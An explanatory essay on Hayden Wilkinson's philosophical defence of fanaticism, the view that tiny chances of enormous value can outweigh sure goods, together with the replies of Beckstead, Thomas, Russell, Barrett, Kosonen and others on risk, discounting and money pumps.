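# Hayden Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism and his work on tiny probabilities and infinite value

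## What is fanaticism, and why would a philosopher defend it?

Hayden Wilkinson is a moral philosopher and decision theorist who defends fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of an enormous good, no matter how tiny, is better than a modest good for certain if the enormous good is large enough. His doctoral thesis at the Australian National University, *Infinite aggregation*, argued that moral theories that add up value do not break down if the universe is infinite. He received his doctorate in 2021 and became a research fellow at Oxford the same year, according to the university's profile *Hayden Wilkinson*. He worked there at the Global Priorities Institute, which studied how people can do the most good and closed in July 2025. He is now a lecturer at the University of Western Australia.

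### Lotteries, value and dominance

The debate is about choices between lotteries, which are options described by their possible outcomes and the probabilities of those outcomes. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* compares two charities. Charity A saves one person for certain, while Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody. A lottery's expected value is the sum of the values of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If each life counts as one unit, A's expected value is 1 and B's is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. Expected value theory is the view that one lottery is better than another exactly when its expected value is greater. On this view B is better, although it will very probably save no one. A 0.1% chance of saving 10,000 people also has an expected value of 10, as does a 10^-26 chance of saving 10^27 people.

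Expected value theory needs some account of how good the outcomes are. In his main paper on the subject, *In defense of fanaticism* (2020; published in *Ethics* in 2022), Wilkinson assumes totalism, the view that an outcome is better the greater the sum of value in all the lives it contains. A world of 2,000 people with 6 units of value each, or 12,000 in total, is therefore better than a world of 1,000 people with 10 units each, or 10,000 in total. Most important for the argument, the total has no upper limit, because there is no limit to how many good lives an outcome might contain. Wilkinson points out that most rival theories share this feature. Even if outcomes are judged by average value, a sufficiently long and blissful life could raise the average to any level.

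He also relies on Stochastic Dominance, a principle much weaker than expected value theory. It says that one lottery is at least as good as another if, for every possible outcome, it is at least as likely to give a result at least that good. If it is also strictly likelier to do so for some outcome, it is better. Suppose a coin lottery pays 1 on heads and 0 on tails, while a die lottery pays 2 on a five or six, 1 on a three or four, and 0 otherwise. The die lottery is better because it has a 2/3 chance of paying at least 1, compared with 1/2 for the coin, and a 1/3 chance of paying at least 2, which the coin never does. Hardly anyone would disagree, however cautious they are about risk. But Stochastic Dominance does not rank Kosonen's two charities, because A is likelier to save at least one person and B is likelier to save at least 1,000.

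### Dyson's Wager and the definition

Wilkinson introduces the problem with a case he calls Dyson's Wager. You have $2,000 to give to one of two charities. The first distributes bednets where malaria is endemic, and your money will prevent one death. No real donor could be certain of this, but Wilkinson stipulates it for simplicity. The second funds speculative research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be everywhere in the far future. The physicist Freeman Dyson argued that, in a universe with the right structure, a computer that hibernated periodically could calculate forever on a finite supply of energy. If such a computer could also run human minds, blissful lives could continue without end. Our universe probably doesn't have the right structure, but it might, so there is a tiny probability that your $2,000 would bring infinitely many blissful lives into existence.

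Given totalism, expected value theory favours the research even if its probability of success is 1 in 10^100 (10^100 is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe), and even if the bednets would save a billion people instead of one. A donor who funds the research will almost certainly have let somebody die for nothing, and Wilkinson admits that favouring it conflicts with his own intuition.

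Some philosophers doubt that infinite value is possible, so Wilkinson states the general principle with finite values only. Fanaticism is the claim that for any probability ε above zero, and any finite value v, some finite value V is large enough to make the risky lottery here better than the safe one:

- Safe: value v with probability 1.
- Risky: value V with probability ε, and value 0 otherwise.

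An opponent may first fix the probability and the safe value, as unfavourably as they like, and the fanatic then has to find a big enough V. On Wilkinson's version of totalism, the scale of value has no natural zero point, much like a temperature scale, so "value 0" could describe a world with billions of happy people in it. The principle is stronger than it looks because it concerns the differences between outcomes.

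Dyson's Wager follows from the finite claim and Stochastic Dominance. By the finite claim, there is some V for which a chance ε of V is better than saving one life for certain. Replacing V with infinitely many blissful lives, at the same probability, can only improve the lottery, so the new lottery is also better than saving one life for certain.

Fanaticism is a much weaker claim than expected value theory. If v is one life and ε is one in a billion, expected value theory makes the risky lottery better exactly when V exceeds a billion lives. Fanaticism requires only that the risky lottery be better once V is large enough. A risk-averse agent might weight a prize by the square of its probability, as the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk would permit. For that agent, a one-in-a-billion chance has a weight of 10^-18, so V has to exceed 10^18 lives. The agent rejects expected value theory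 but is still a fanatic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, views of Buchak's kind are fanatical whenever their scale for payoffs is unbounded and a higher probability always carries more weight.

"Fanaticism" is a technical term here and has nothing to do with zealotry. Katsafanas's *Fanaticism and Sacred Values* discusses the ordinary notion, which Locke, Hume and Kant analysed as unwavering commitment to an ideal and refusal to expose it to rational criticism. Someone can accept Wilkinson's principle tentatively, after a long argument, without belonging to any movement.

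Few philosophers have wanted to defend Fanaticism. Several think that a theory is refuted if it has fanatical implications, and Nick Bostrom's case of Pascal's mugging is a well-known attack of this sort. The defenders Wilkinson names, including Blaise Pascal and Derek Parfit, mostly accepted fanatical verdicts because expected value theory implies them. Wilkinson thinks the case for Fanaticism doesn't depend on expected value theory, because much weaker premises also lead to it.

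Wilkinson answers the intuition that Fanaticism is absurd with evidence that people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000. In another, many respondents thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These findings weaken the appeal to intuition, though perhaps less than he suggests, because they show that people wrongly ignore chances of 1 in 100, which are far larger than 1 in 10^100. His first argument for Fanaticism also depends on intuitions about probability.

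### The continuum argument

That argument originates with Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. Wilkinson's version starts with saving one stranger's life for certain. A lottery that saves 10^10 lives with probability 0.999999, and otherwise saves nobody, seems clearly better, since it multiplies the payoff by ten billion and lowers the probability by only one part in a million. A lottery that saves 10^(10^10) lives with probability 0.999999^2, or about 0.999998, seems better still, and if you think that number of lives is too small, some larger number should be enough.

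Repeating this step n times leaves a probability of 0.999999^n of saving anyone. This probability falls slowly, taking about 693,000 steps to reach one half. It is about 1 in 22,000 after ten million steps and drops below one in a billion after about 20.7 million. If each lottery in the sequence is better than the one before it, the last is better than the first, so a chance of less than one in a billion of saving some unimaginable number of people is better than saving one person for certain.

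The argument has two premises. The first is transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Wilkinson calls the second Minimal Trade-Offs. On this premise, there is a fixed fraction r, less than 1, such that for any payoff and probability, a large enough increase in the payoff makes up for multiplying the probability by r. In the example, r is 0.999999.

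It matters that r stays fixed, because if the acceptable reductions could shrink as the sequence went on, the probability might never get near zero. For example, reductions of a quarter, then an eighth, then a sixteenth, and so on would never take it below one half. With a fixed r, the probability eventually drops below any ε you choose. Stochastic Dominance then completes the argument, because the final payoff with probability ε is better than the same payoff with a probability slightly lower than ε. No step involves calculating an expected value.

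Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, tell the same story about a single person. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one for a hundred years that works with probability 0.999^2, and so on. Each swap seems worth making. After 50,000 swaps, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night.

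From this they conclude that every theory of lotteries must be reckless, be timid, or give up transitivity. "Reckless" is their word for what is very nearly Wilkinson's Fanaticism. A timid theory holds that in some cases a slight drop in the probability of a payoff outweighs any finite increase in its size, however small we require the drop to be. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set aside the option of giving up transitivity, and refer readers to Larry Temkin's extensive work on it. Wilkinson keeps transitivity because he thinks the best arguments against it assume several distinct kinds of moral value, and he is considering theories with only one.

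### Two ways to refuse the trades

That leaves timidity as the main refuge for anyone who wants to avoid Fanaticism, and there are two standard ways of getting there.

One is bounded utility, where utility is a scale for weighing risks that need not match the scale of value. On a bounded scale, extra value adds less and less utility, and the total never passes a ceiling. Suppose we rank lotteries by expected utility, and the utility of saving n lives is n / (n + 1,000), which has a ceiling of 1. Saving one life has a utility of 1/1,001, and saving 10^10 lives has a utility of about 0.9999999. The first trade in Wilkinson's sequence is then excellent, with an expected utility of about 0.9999989. The second is bad, because its probability of success is about 0.999998 and its expected utility cannot be higher than that, whatever the prize. Fanaticism also fails, because a chance of 1 in 1,001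 or less of saving any finite number of lives is never better than saving one life for certain. A different bounded formula would only change the point at which we refuse.

This is quite natural for money. A person could reasonably take $1 million over a 1 in 10^100 chance of a blank cheque, because money can only do so much for them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the idea is less promising in ethics, where it is hard to see why saving a third person should count for less because you have already saved two others.

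The other way is small-probability discounting, which treats outcomes whose probability falls below some threshold as if they could not happen. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed it in a 1714 letter, and Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently revived it. If you set the threshold at one in a billion and followed expected value theory for everything above it, you would accept about 20.7 million of the trades and then refuse the next one, however large the prize.

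The simple version has a flaw that Beckstead and Thomas regard as fatal. A 50% chance of ten happy years can be divided into countless slightly different ways those years could go, each with a probability below the threshold. If you describe the outcomes that finely, you ignore all of them. Their revised version ignores only extreme payoffs, except to break ties. A payoff is extreme if the chance of doing at least that well, or at least that badly, is below the threshold. This version avoids the flaw and still blocks Fanaticism.

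Wilkinson concedes that he sees no obvious problem with rejecting Minimal Trade-Offs, except that doing so is counterintuitive. He also accepts that a reader may find it easier to believe in a cut-off somewhere among the probabilities, perhaps a vague or unknown one, than in Fanaticism.

Beckstead and Thomas raise a stronger objection to timid theories. Suppose such a theory prefers a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 9.9% chance of saving any number at all. Now suppose the 10% option is changed so that, if you win, you have a 99% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 1% chance of saving 999. This is surely better. A second change, surely also an improvement, raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After a thousand such changes, you have a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 people and otherwise save no one. The theory ranks this below the original option, so anyone who accepts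 both the theory and transitivity must say that at least one of the changes is not an improvement. They must then hold that one extra life, at a probability of 0.1%, matters at least as much as multiplying by ten the number saved at a probability of 9.9%.

That is uncomfortable to say, but a defender of bounded utility can say it, because near the upper bound a tenfold increase in lives adds almost nothing to utility. The continuum argument therefore persuades only people who are more confident in the trades than they are that Fanaticism is false. For everyone else, Wilkinson has further arguments about consistency between lotteries and the relevance of events we cannot affect.

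## Why does Wilkinson think denying fanaticism is worse, and does the argument survive Russell's objection?

In his remaining arguments, Wilkinson tries to show that the opponent of Fanaticism is inconsistent. In each, the opponent's ranking of two lotteries changes because of something that should make no difference, such as the units of value or the history of ancient Egypt.

### The scale dilemma

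Wilkinson accepts Scale Independence, which he thinks requires that if one lottery is better than another, it stays better when every value in both is multiplied by the same positive number. This fails for money, but under totalism the hundredth life adds as much value as the first. He also argues that totalism has no natural unit. Outcomes worth 1 and 2 on one scale are worth 100 and 200 on another equally good scale, so a rule for weighing risks that treats the two pairs differently relies on facts that the theory of value doesn't contain.

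Suppose Fanaticism is false. Then for some probability and some sure good, say 1% and saving 100 lives, a 1% chance of a prize is never better than saving the 100 lives for certain, however large the prize. Someone who denies Fanaticism still has to compare 1% chances of prizes with smaller sure goods.

Scale Independence fails if a 1% chance of a big enough prize is better than some smaller sure good. Suppose utility is bounded, and saving n lives has a utility of n / (n + 1,000). A 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected utility of 0.005, and saving one life for certain has a utility of about 0.001, so the gamble is better. If the numbers of lives are multiplied by 100, the ranking reverses, because a 1% chance of saving 100,000 lives has an expected utility of about 0.0099, while saving 100 for certain has a utility of about 0.091.

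If no prize at 1% is better than any sure good, however small, then a 1% chance of saving any number of people is no better than curing one headache for certain. To stop the continuum argument from leading back to Fanaticism, the opponent must then hold that there are two probabilities between 1% and 100%, as close together as you like, where no prize at the lower one is better than the most trivial gain at the higher one. Small-probability discounting has this feature at its threshold. If the threshold is one in a billion, a chance just above it of curing a headache is better than a chance just below it of saving 10^100 lives. Wilkinson finds this absurd, and adds that nobody can estimate probabilities finely enough to follow such a rule. Fanaticism also has a jump, between no chance and any chance above zero, but he thinks that jump is easier to accept because it marks a difference in kind.

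A defender of bounded utility can accept that scale matters, since they never claimed we should weigh risks in proportion to value. The contrast with money therefore doesn't settle much. The point about units is harder to answer, because the formula gives the number 1,000 a special role. The defender could reply that a life is a natural unit, but Wilkinson thinks building such a unit into totalism would complicate the theory for no independent reason.

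### Ancient Egypt

Jeff McMahan and Derek Parfit argued against the view that an outcome is better the higher the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. On that view, they pointed out, whether it is good to create a person today depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, which seems absurd.

Wilkinson argues that opponents of Fanaticism face the same problem. Some hold views that violate Background Independence, the principle that adding the same fixed value to every outcome of two lotteries does not change which is better. On the formula above, saving 100 lives for certain was better than a 1% chance of saving 100,000. But if the formula applies to all the good lives in history, and a million people had good lives in ancient Egypt, the gamble adds about nine times as much expected utility as saving the 100. A donor would therefore need to know how many people had good lives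 in ancient Egypt to decide which option is better.

An opponent who accepts Background Independence still has to deal with uncertainty about Egypt. Here Wilkinson relies on a result about background uncertainty, which is uncertainty about value that our choice does not affect. Tarsney (2020) showed in *Exceeding Expectations* that enough background uncertainty of the right kind can make one lottery stochastically dominate another that it otherwise would not.

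An example shows how, using illustrative numbers that come from neither philosopher. The safe lottery gives a value of 1 for certain. The risky one gives 10,000 with probability 0.01, and otherwise 0. Neither dominates the other. Let B be the unknown value of what happened in ancient Egypt, independent of both lotteries. B follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, so extreme values are unlikely but much less unlikely than on a normal curve. The distribution is centred on 0 with a scale of 200, so B has a 50% chance of lying between −200 and 200. The table gives the probability that the total value reaches various levels.

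| Total value of at least | Risky + B | Safe + B |
|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 0.938 | 0.937 |
| 0 | 0.505 | 0.502 |
| 1,000 | 0.072 | 0.063 |

The risky lottery does better at every other level too, so risky + B stochastically dominates safe + B. (Page 470 of Wilkinson's published paper names safe + B as the dominant lottery, which is a slip.)

To see why, take the level 0. The sure gain of 1 raises the total to 0 only if B falls short by no more than 1, which has a probability of about 0.0016. The prize of 10,000 does so if B falls short by no more than 10,000 (probability about 0.49) and the lottery pays out (probability 0.01). The chance of both is about 0.0049. B's tails have to be heavy for the lottery to keep this advantage at very low levels.

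Someone who denies Fanaticism must say that, for some probability and some sure good, the risky lottery is never better than the safe one, however large its prize. Now let B be the uncertain value of things they can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. For a suitable B and a large enough prize, Stochastic Dominance makes risky + B better than safe + B. So their ranking of the two options depends on how uncertain they are about ancient Egypt.

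In this argument, B must be very spread out when the probability is very small. Wilkinson uses a Cauchy distribution whose scale is at least the sure value divided by the probability. In the example, that minimum is 1 / 0.01 = 100, so a scale of 200 is enough. For one life against a chance of 1 in 10^100, the scale would have to be at least 10^100 lives, and nobody is that uncertain about Egypt. But the argument requires only that such uncertainty would be irrelevant if we had it. Wilkinson concedes that this version is less devastating than the original, because a person may know enough about Egypt to rule out the troublesome distributions.

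Tarsney draws a different lesson from his result, proposing that an option is irrational only if another stochastically dominates it. We would then have to follow expected value closely in ordinary choices, but could turn down long shots. In one of his examples, you are 95% confident that the background value lies within 500 lives of zero. You can do nothing, or take a gamble with a 50% chance of causing one death and a probability p of saving two people. The gamble has the higher expected value once p exceeds 25%, and it dominates doing nothing once p exceeds about 25.2%. If the gamble could instead save 2,000 people, it has the higher expected value once p exceeds 0.025%, but it dominates only above about 0.3%, twelve times as high.

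### The Indus Valley

Wilkinson's last argument concerns the Indus Valley Civilisation, which archaeologists know less well than Egypt. Let B now be the value of what happened there, and suppose that years of digging would reveal it exactly. If it turns out to be b, you will choose between the risky and safe lotteries with b added to every outcome of each. By Background Independence, an opponent of Fanaticism will then say that the risky lottery is no better, whatever b is. But before the digging starts, Stochastic Dominance requires them to say that risky + B is better than safe + B. They know that they would abandon this preference if they learned the value of B, whatever it turned out to be. Wilkinson calls this "deeply irrational" and thinks it worse than Fanaticism.

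### Russell's reply

Russell (2023) answered in *On two arguments for fanaticism* that the general principles behind such arguments count against Fanaticism. His reply uses lotteries like the St Petersburg game, in which you toss a coin until it lands heads. You win 2 if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Every prize is finite, but each adds 1 to the expected value (1/2 × 2, 1/4 × 4, and so on), so the expected value is infinite. According to expected value theory, the game is therefore better than any prize you can win from it.

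Every fanatical theory has a game like this. Under fanaticism, each prize can be so large that the game's small chance of winning it is better than getting the previous prize for certain. The whole game is then better than any of its prizes.

Russell's first target is a version of Beckstead and Thomas's Egyptology argument, in which lives in a distant galaxy exist only if one of the lotteries pays out. The most natural principle to support it is full Separability, which says that adding the same unaffected events to two lotteries does not change which is better, even if those events are uncertain and correlated with the lotteries. The problem arises with two lotteries that depend on an extra coin toss. Lottery H lets you play the St Petersburg game if the coin lands heads and gives you nothing if it lands tails. Lottery T does the opposite. They offer the same prizes with the same probabilities,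 so they are equally good. Now suppose a distant galaxy will gain exactly what H would pay, whichever lottery you choose.

| | Heads, game pays 2 | Heads, game pays 4 | Heads, 8 or more | Tails, game pays 2 | Tails, game pays 4 | Tails, 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| H | 2 | 4 | 8, 16, … | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8, 16, … |
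| H + H | 4 | 8 | 16, 32, … | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T + H | 2 | 4 | 8, 16, … | 2 | 4 | 8, 16, … |

H + H gives 0 with probability 1/2, and T + H gives 2 with probability 1/2. Both give 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Stochastic Dominance implies that T + H is better, but Separability implies that the two are equally good. Russell adapts the proof from 2009 work by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, which Zachary Goodsell applied to population ethics in 2021. The proof doesn't assume Fanaticism, so any totalist who accepts Stochastic Dominance has to give up full Separability.

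One can keep both principles and reject fanaticism by giving up totalism. Russell describes a view that does this, on which nearby value and distant value each have their own ceiling. Once the value in a distant galaxy is close to its ceiling, no further good there can make up for a large loss here.

The two-coin case does not affect Wilkinson's own Egyptology argument, where B is independent of the lotteries. Russell has a separate objection to the Indology argument. He takes it to rest on a principle he calls Negative Reflection, which says that if one lottery would be no better than another whatever the answer to some question, then it is no better now. Let X and Y be two independent games of the St Petersburg kind, with each of Y's prizes one step higher than X's. Stochastic Dominance implies that Y is better than X. But if you found out what Y pays, it would be some finite prize, and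 the unplayed game X is better than any finite prize. Y would therefore be no better than X whatever you found out, so Negative Reflection implies that Y is no better now.

Stochastic Dominance and Negative Reflection therefore imply that Fanaticism is false. Since the Indology argument uses both to show that Fanaticism is true, its premises are inconsistent. The fanatic is also in the position that Wilkinson found irrational, because they prefer Y while knowing that they would give up this preference once they learned Y's outcome.

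Russell says he does not know whether Fanaticism is true, and he also found a weaker principle that points towards it. The principle is a sure-thing principle for finitely many possibilities: if two lotteries are equally good when some event fails to happen, then whichever is better when it does happen is better overall. Together with Background Independence and a few further assumptions, it implies Fanaticism about gains or the matching view about losses. For example, suppose the utility of n happy lives is −2^−n, which rises towards an upper limit of 0. Adding the same number of lives to every outcome never changes a ranking, so Background Independence holds. But if unhappy lives count as negative numbers, ten of them have a utility of −1,024, and utility has no lower limit, so a tiny chance of enough suffering is worse than any given certain loss.

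### Wilkinson's repair

In *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (2024), Wilkinson accepts that full Separability is false and looks for a weaker principle. One candidate, which Russell had considered, applies only when the background has finitely many possible values. It would be enough for the distant-galaxy argument, where the background has only two possible values. But Wilkinson rejects it because any reason to accept it seems to be a reason to accept full Separability too. It would also let today's choices depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played the St Petersburg game. It would rarely apply in practice, since even someone who knew that the value of ancient Egypt lay between 0 and 1,000 would face infinitely many possible values.

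Wilkinson proposes restricting Separability to cases where the background is independent of both lotteries, so that learning how either turned out tells you nothing about it. Ancient Egypt usually meets this condition, but the principle doesn't apply to the two-coin case, because the distant galaxy gains exactly when H yields its good outcome. The argument with the Cauchy distribution still works. Wilkinson knows of no conflict among this principle, Stochastic Dominance and Fanaticism.

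Wilkinson's earlier paper already defined adding two lotteries as running them independently, so the restriction is not merely ad hoc. But he still needs a reason to accept the restricted principle that isn't equally a reason to accept the full one. He suggests we should keep as much of Separability as Stochastic Dominance and transitivity allow. This gives some support to a restriction, but it doesn't favour his restriction over the finite one, which is also consistent.

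He then considers a sure-thing principle that covers infinitely many possibilities. Under this principle, if one lottery is at least as good as another whatever the answer to some question, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better given some answer, it is better overall. This would support Separability for independent lotteries, but Russell and Yoaav Isaacs showed in 2021 that the principle conflicts with Fanaticism. Two independent St Petersburg games with the same prizes are equally good. But the second game is better than any prize the first yields, so the principle implies that the second game is better.

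Wilkinson replaces it with what he calls the Sure, Same-But-Shifted Thing Principle. This applies only if every answer to the question leaves you comparing the same two lotteries, with the same amount added to every outcome of both. If the first lottery is at least as good as the second whatever the answer, it is at least as good overall. Learning the value of B meets this condition. If B is 50, you compare risky and safe with 50 added to both, and if B is −3, with 3 subtracted from both. But learning what the first St Petersburg game pays leaves you comparing the second game with 2, or 4, or 8, so the principle does not apply to the two games and the clash disappears.

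### Is the restriction principled?

Wilkinson argues that the new principle has its own justification. If you learn only the value of B, the differences between the outcomes stay the same, whatever that value is. So if differences in value matter more fundamentally than absolute amounts, learning B's value changes nothing relevant to the comparison.

That reason supports the weaker principle but not the stronger one, and it does not explain why the stronger one is wrong. The stronger principle is based on the thought that if you would reach the same verdict whatever you learned, you should reach it now. This seems just as compelling when the comparisons differ. Russell had already complained that the reasons for such weakened principles seem to support the full versions equally well. The new justification also depends on the assumption that adding a fixed amount to every outcome makes no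 difference, which anyone who uses the formula n / (n + 1,000) for the total value of the world denies.

A further gap in the argument is that the new principle does not rule out the view that the risky and safe lotteries are incomparable. Together with Stochastic Dominance, it does rule out the view that the safe lottery is at least as good as the risky one, since safe + B would then have to be at least as good as risky + B. But on Tarsney's theory, one lottery is better than another only if it stochastically dominates it. That theory satisfies Stochastic Dominance, Background Independence and the new principle, and it is not fanatical. To get from the new principle to Fanaticism, Wilkinson therefore also has to assume that the two lotteries are comparable. Russell made a similar point about his own argument from the finite sure-thing principle, which also fails to rule out Tarsney's theory.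 But he called Tarsney's rejection of Fanaticism half-hearted, since on that theory the long shot is no worse than the sure thing.

Separability for independent lotteries also implies much more than Fanaticism. By Tarsney's result, whenever one lottery has a higher expected value than another, adding some independent lottery B to both makes the first stochastically dominant. Together with Stochastic Dominance, the principle yields almost all of expected value theory, apart from some ties, and leaves almost no room for caution about risk. Wilkinson recognises this, so he drops one possible defence of restricting the principle to independent lotteries. On that defence, correlated backgrounds might matter because H + H looks riskier than T + H, since it doubles a bet that T + H hedges. But someone who accepts his principle has to ignore that kind of riskiness almost everywhere else.

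Wilkinson does not regard near-neutrality about risk as a drawback, since he had already suggested in 2022 that we might as well accept expected value theory. But it makes his premises more controversial than they first appear. Anyone who thinks it reasonable to save one life for certain rather than take a 50.1% chance of saving two must reject one of those premises, whatever they think about tiny probabilities.

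## Should tiny probabilities decide real choices, such as those about AI catastrophe?

Someone could accept all these arguments and still doubt that a person with only rough estimates and one lifetime should act on a one-in-a-billion chance. Wilkinson's 2022 paper answers three objections of this kind before it argues for Fanaticism. The debate continued in *Ethics*, which had published Wilkinson's paper, with Bottomley and Williamson's *On the Offense against Fanaticism* in January 2025. A month earlier, Barrett (2024) had defended the opposing view in *In Defense of Moderation*.

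### Intuition, tolerance and mortality

The simplest objection is that Fanaticism is absurd. Wilkinson answers it with the studies of jurors and of attitudes to surgery, and with another in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Barrett grants that first reactions can mislead us, but says that the more he reflects, the more convinced he is that Fanaticism is absurd. One of his reasons is that fanatics must value the St Petersburg game above every prize it can pay. A habit of ignoring 1% risks doesn't explain away that objection.

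Nicholas Smith objects that people have limited time and computing power, so no rule of rational choice can require them to get probabilities exactly right. Every theory lets us ignore outcomes with a probability of zero. If that rule must allow a margin of error, we may also ignore outcomes whose probability is below some small number ε.

Wilkinson points out that ε might vary from one lottery to another. For lotteries with finitely many outcomes, Smith prefers to set ε below the probability of the least likely one, which is compatible with Fanaticism. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon wanted a fixed threshold, which is incompatible with Fanaticism. But if every rule needs a margin of error, so does the rule that we may ignore probabilities below ε. We may then ignore those below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually all of them. A defender of the threshold could avoid this conclusion by saying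 that the threshold is vague, like the boundary between a heap of sand and a few grains. But that would mean giving up the claim that every rule needs a margin of error, which was Smith's reason for having a threshold.

A common argument for expected value theory is that maximising expected value gives good results over many independent choices. Bradley Monton replies that we live only once. A person who took a one-in-a-billion gamble every day for eighty years would have about a 1 in 34,000 chance of ever winning.

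Wilkinson finds this persuasive for choices about one's own life. But he argues that ethics is concerned with how the whole world goes, which depends on countless people's choices. If they all maximise expected value, even the long shots eventually succeed. He admits that this isn't decisive, since a person might reasonably care about how much good they actually do. The reply also requires an enormous number of people. If ten billion people each took a gamble with a chance of 1 in 10^100 every day for eighty years, the probability that anyone ever won would be about 3 in 10^86. Wilkinson notes that the universe plausibly contains infinitely many decision-makers, and his reply depends on this for gambles like that one.

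### Does risk aversion offer a way out?

A risk-averse fanatic can still turn down most real long shots by demanding a far larger prize than expected value theory does. Some philosophers think this caution disappears over a lifetime of choices, but Wilkinson disagrees.

In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson compares a charity that will cure one person of blindness for certain with one that has a 1% chance of curing 101 people. The gamble has the higher expected number of cures, 1.01 against 1. For a donor whose utility is the square root of the number cured, a single sure cure has a utility of 1 and a single gamble has an expected utility of about 0.1. But if the donor faces the same choice more than about 2,540 times, always gambling has the higher expected utility, because the total number cured becomes fairly predictable.

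The number of repetitions needed before a donor switches depends on their attitude to risk. It is about 5,060 if utility is the logarithm of one plus the number cured, and about 320,000 for someone who weights each gain by the square of its probability. (The preprint gives 11, which must be a slip, since 11 gambles still leave a 90% chance of curing nobody.) Some risk-averse people never switch, and nobody who is risk-averse in these ways switches when the two expected values are equal.

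The disagreement also persists when the stakes are high, because a lifetime of small gambles can't average out the risk of one enormous one. Wilkinson's examples include Harry Truman's decision to use nuclear weapons and Norman Borlaug's decision to research new kinds of wheat. He concludes that risk aversion still makes a difference over the long run, and that it matters most in rare choices with very high stakes. A government's decision about a dangerous AI system would presumably be one of these choices.

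He rules out this response only for people who accept evidential decision theory, on which your choice counts as evidence about the world. Suppose a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you also to take an open box containing $1,000. Under evidential decision theory, you should take only the closed box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there. Under causal decision theory, you should take both, because your choice can't change what is in them.

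Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, applies this idea to a rescue. You can save one person from drowning for certain, or spin a roulette wheel with a 1 in 37 chance of saving 38. Suppose infinitely many people elsewhere in the universe face the same choice and tend to choose as you do. If you spin, you learn that many more of them spin too. By the law of large numbers, those who spin save an average of 38/37, or about 1.03, people each, while those who play safe save exactly one. Spinning is therefore certain to give the better overall result, so you should spin on even the most cautious theory. With finitely many people the argument fails, because some attitudes to risk are cautious enough to still rule out spinning.

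The argument rests on several empirical assumptions:

- Infinitely many agents face choices like yours. Wilkinson cites leading cosmological theories on which the universe is infinite, and argues that any probability above zero of there being infinitely many such agents is enough.
- Your choice is evidence, perhaps weak evidence, of what they choose.
- Agents who tend to choose as you do outnumber those who tend to do the opposite. Cosmology doesn't settle this, so Wilkinson infers it from the people we know.

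He also assumes that morality adds up value impartially across the whole universe. Anyone who accepts causal decision theory can ignore the argument. Wilkinson also allows that someone who finds risk neutrality deeply implausible might treat the argument as a reason to reject evidential decision theory.

### Discounting and money pumps

Small-probability discounting is a more direct way to refuse long shots. Petra Kosonen, who wrote her Oxford thesis on tiny probabilities of vast value, argues in *Tiny probabilities of great value* that this and every other alternative to Fanaticism has serious problems. She argues that Fanaticism has a serious problem too, because fanatics are vulnerable to money pumps, which are sequences of offers that lead someone to pay for what they could have had for free.

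Suppose you have a ticket for a St Petersburg game that always pays $1 more than the standard game, so its prizes are $3, $5, $9 and so on. When you learn what you have won, you may pay $100 to swap your winnings for an unplayed standard game. A fanatic who cares only about the amount of money will always swap, because the unplayed game is better than any finite prize. Before your game is played, you may pay $50 to cancel the later offer. If you don't, you know you will end up with the standard game and be $100 poorer. So you pay $50 to keep a ticket you could have kept for nothing by turning down both offers. Kosonen credits the original argument to Russell and Isaacs.

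People who discount small probabilities face the same problem. Barrett, drawing on Kosonen's work, imagines someone who ignores chances of 5% or less. There is a 10% chance that two boxes, Safe and Risky, are winners. If they are, Safe contains $1,000, while Risky is equally likely to contain $1,000,000 or nothing. If they aren't, Safe contains $10 and Risky contains $20.

The jackpot has a 5% chance overall, so this person ignores it. They value Risky at $20 and Safe at $109, so they will pay to get Safe. Then they learn whether the boxes are winners. If they aren't, Risky is better by $10. If they are, the jackpot now has a 50% chance and Risky is worth $500,000. Either way, they pay again, this time to swap Safe for Risky, which they could have taken for free at the start.

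Barrett thinks fanatics fare worse than discounters, because there is no limit to what they would pay for the unplayed game. But the fanatics' problem arises only in a game with infinitely many possible prizes, while the discounters' problem arises with two boxes and a few ordinary sums. Kosonen leaves open whether we can learn much about finite cases from the infinite ones.

Barrett also uses vagueness to answer the continuum argument. If the threshold is vague, no single trade seems to cross it, just as removing one grain never seems to destroy a heap. That would explain why each of the devil's offers looks good even though the final ticket is terrible. A vague threshold is also more plausible than an exact one, because proposals range from Buffon's 1 in 10,000 to Monton's 1 in two quadrillion.

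Kowalczyk raises a further objection to discounting in *Saving Fanaticism*. A volcano threatens two islands, and your boat can go to only one. You are certain to reach the small island, where there is one person, but have a 1/3 chance of reaching the large one, where there are four. Suppose you don't know which of the five people is on the small island. Going there gives each of them a 1/5 chance of rescue, or 3/15. Going to the large island gives each of them 4/5 × 1/3, or 4/15. Since everyone has a better chance if you head for the large island, that seems to be the better choice, and learning who is on which island shouldn't change this.

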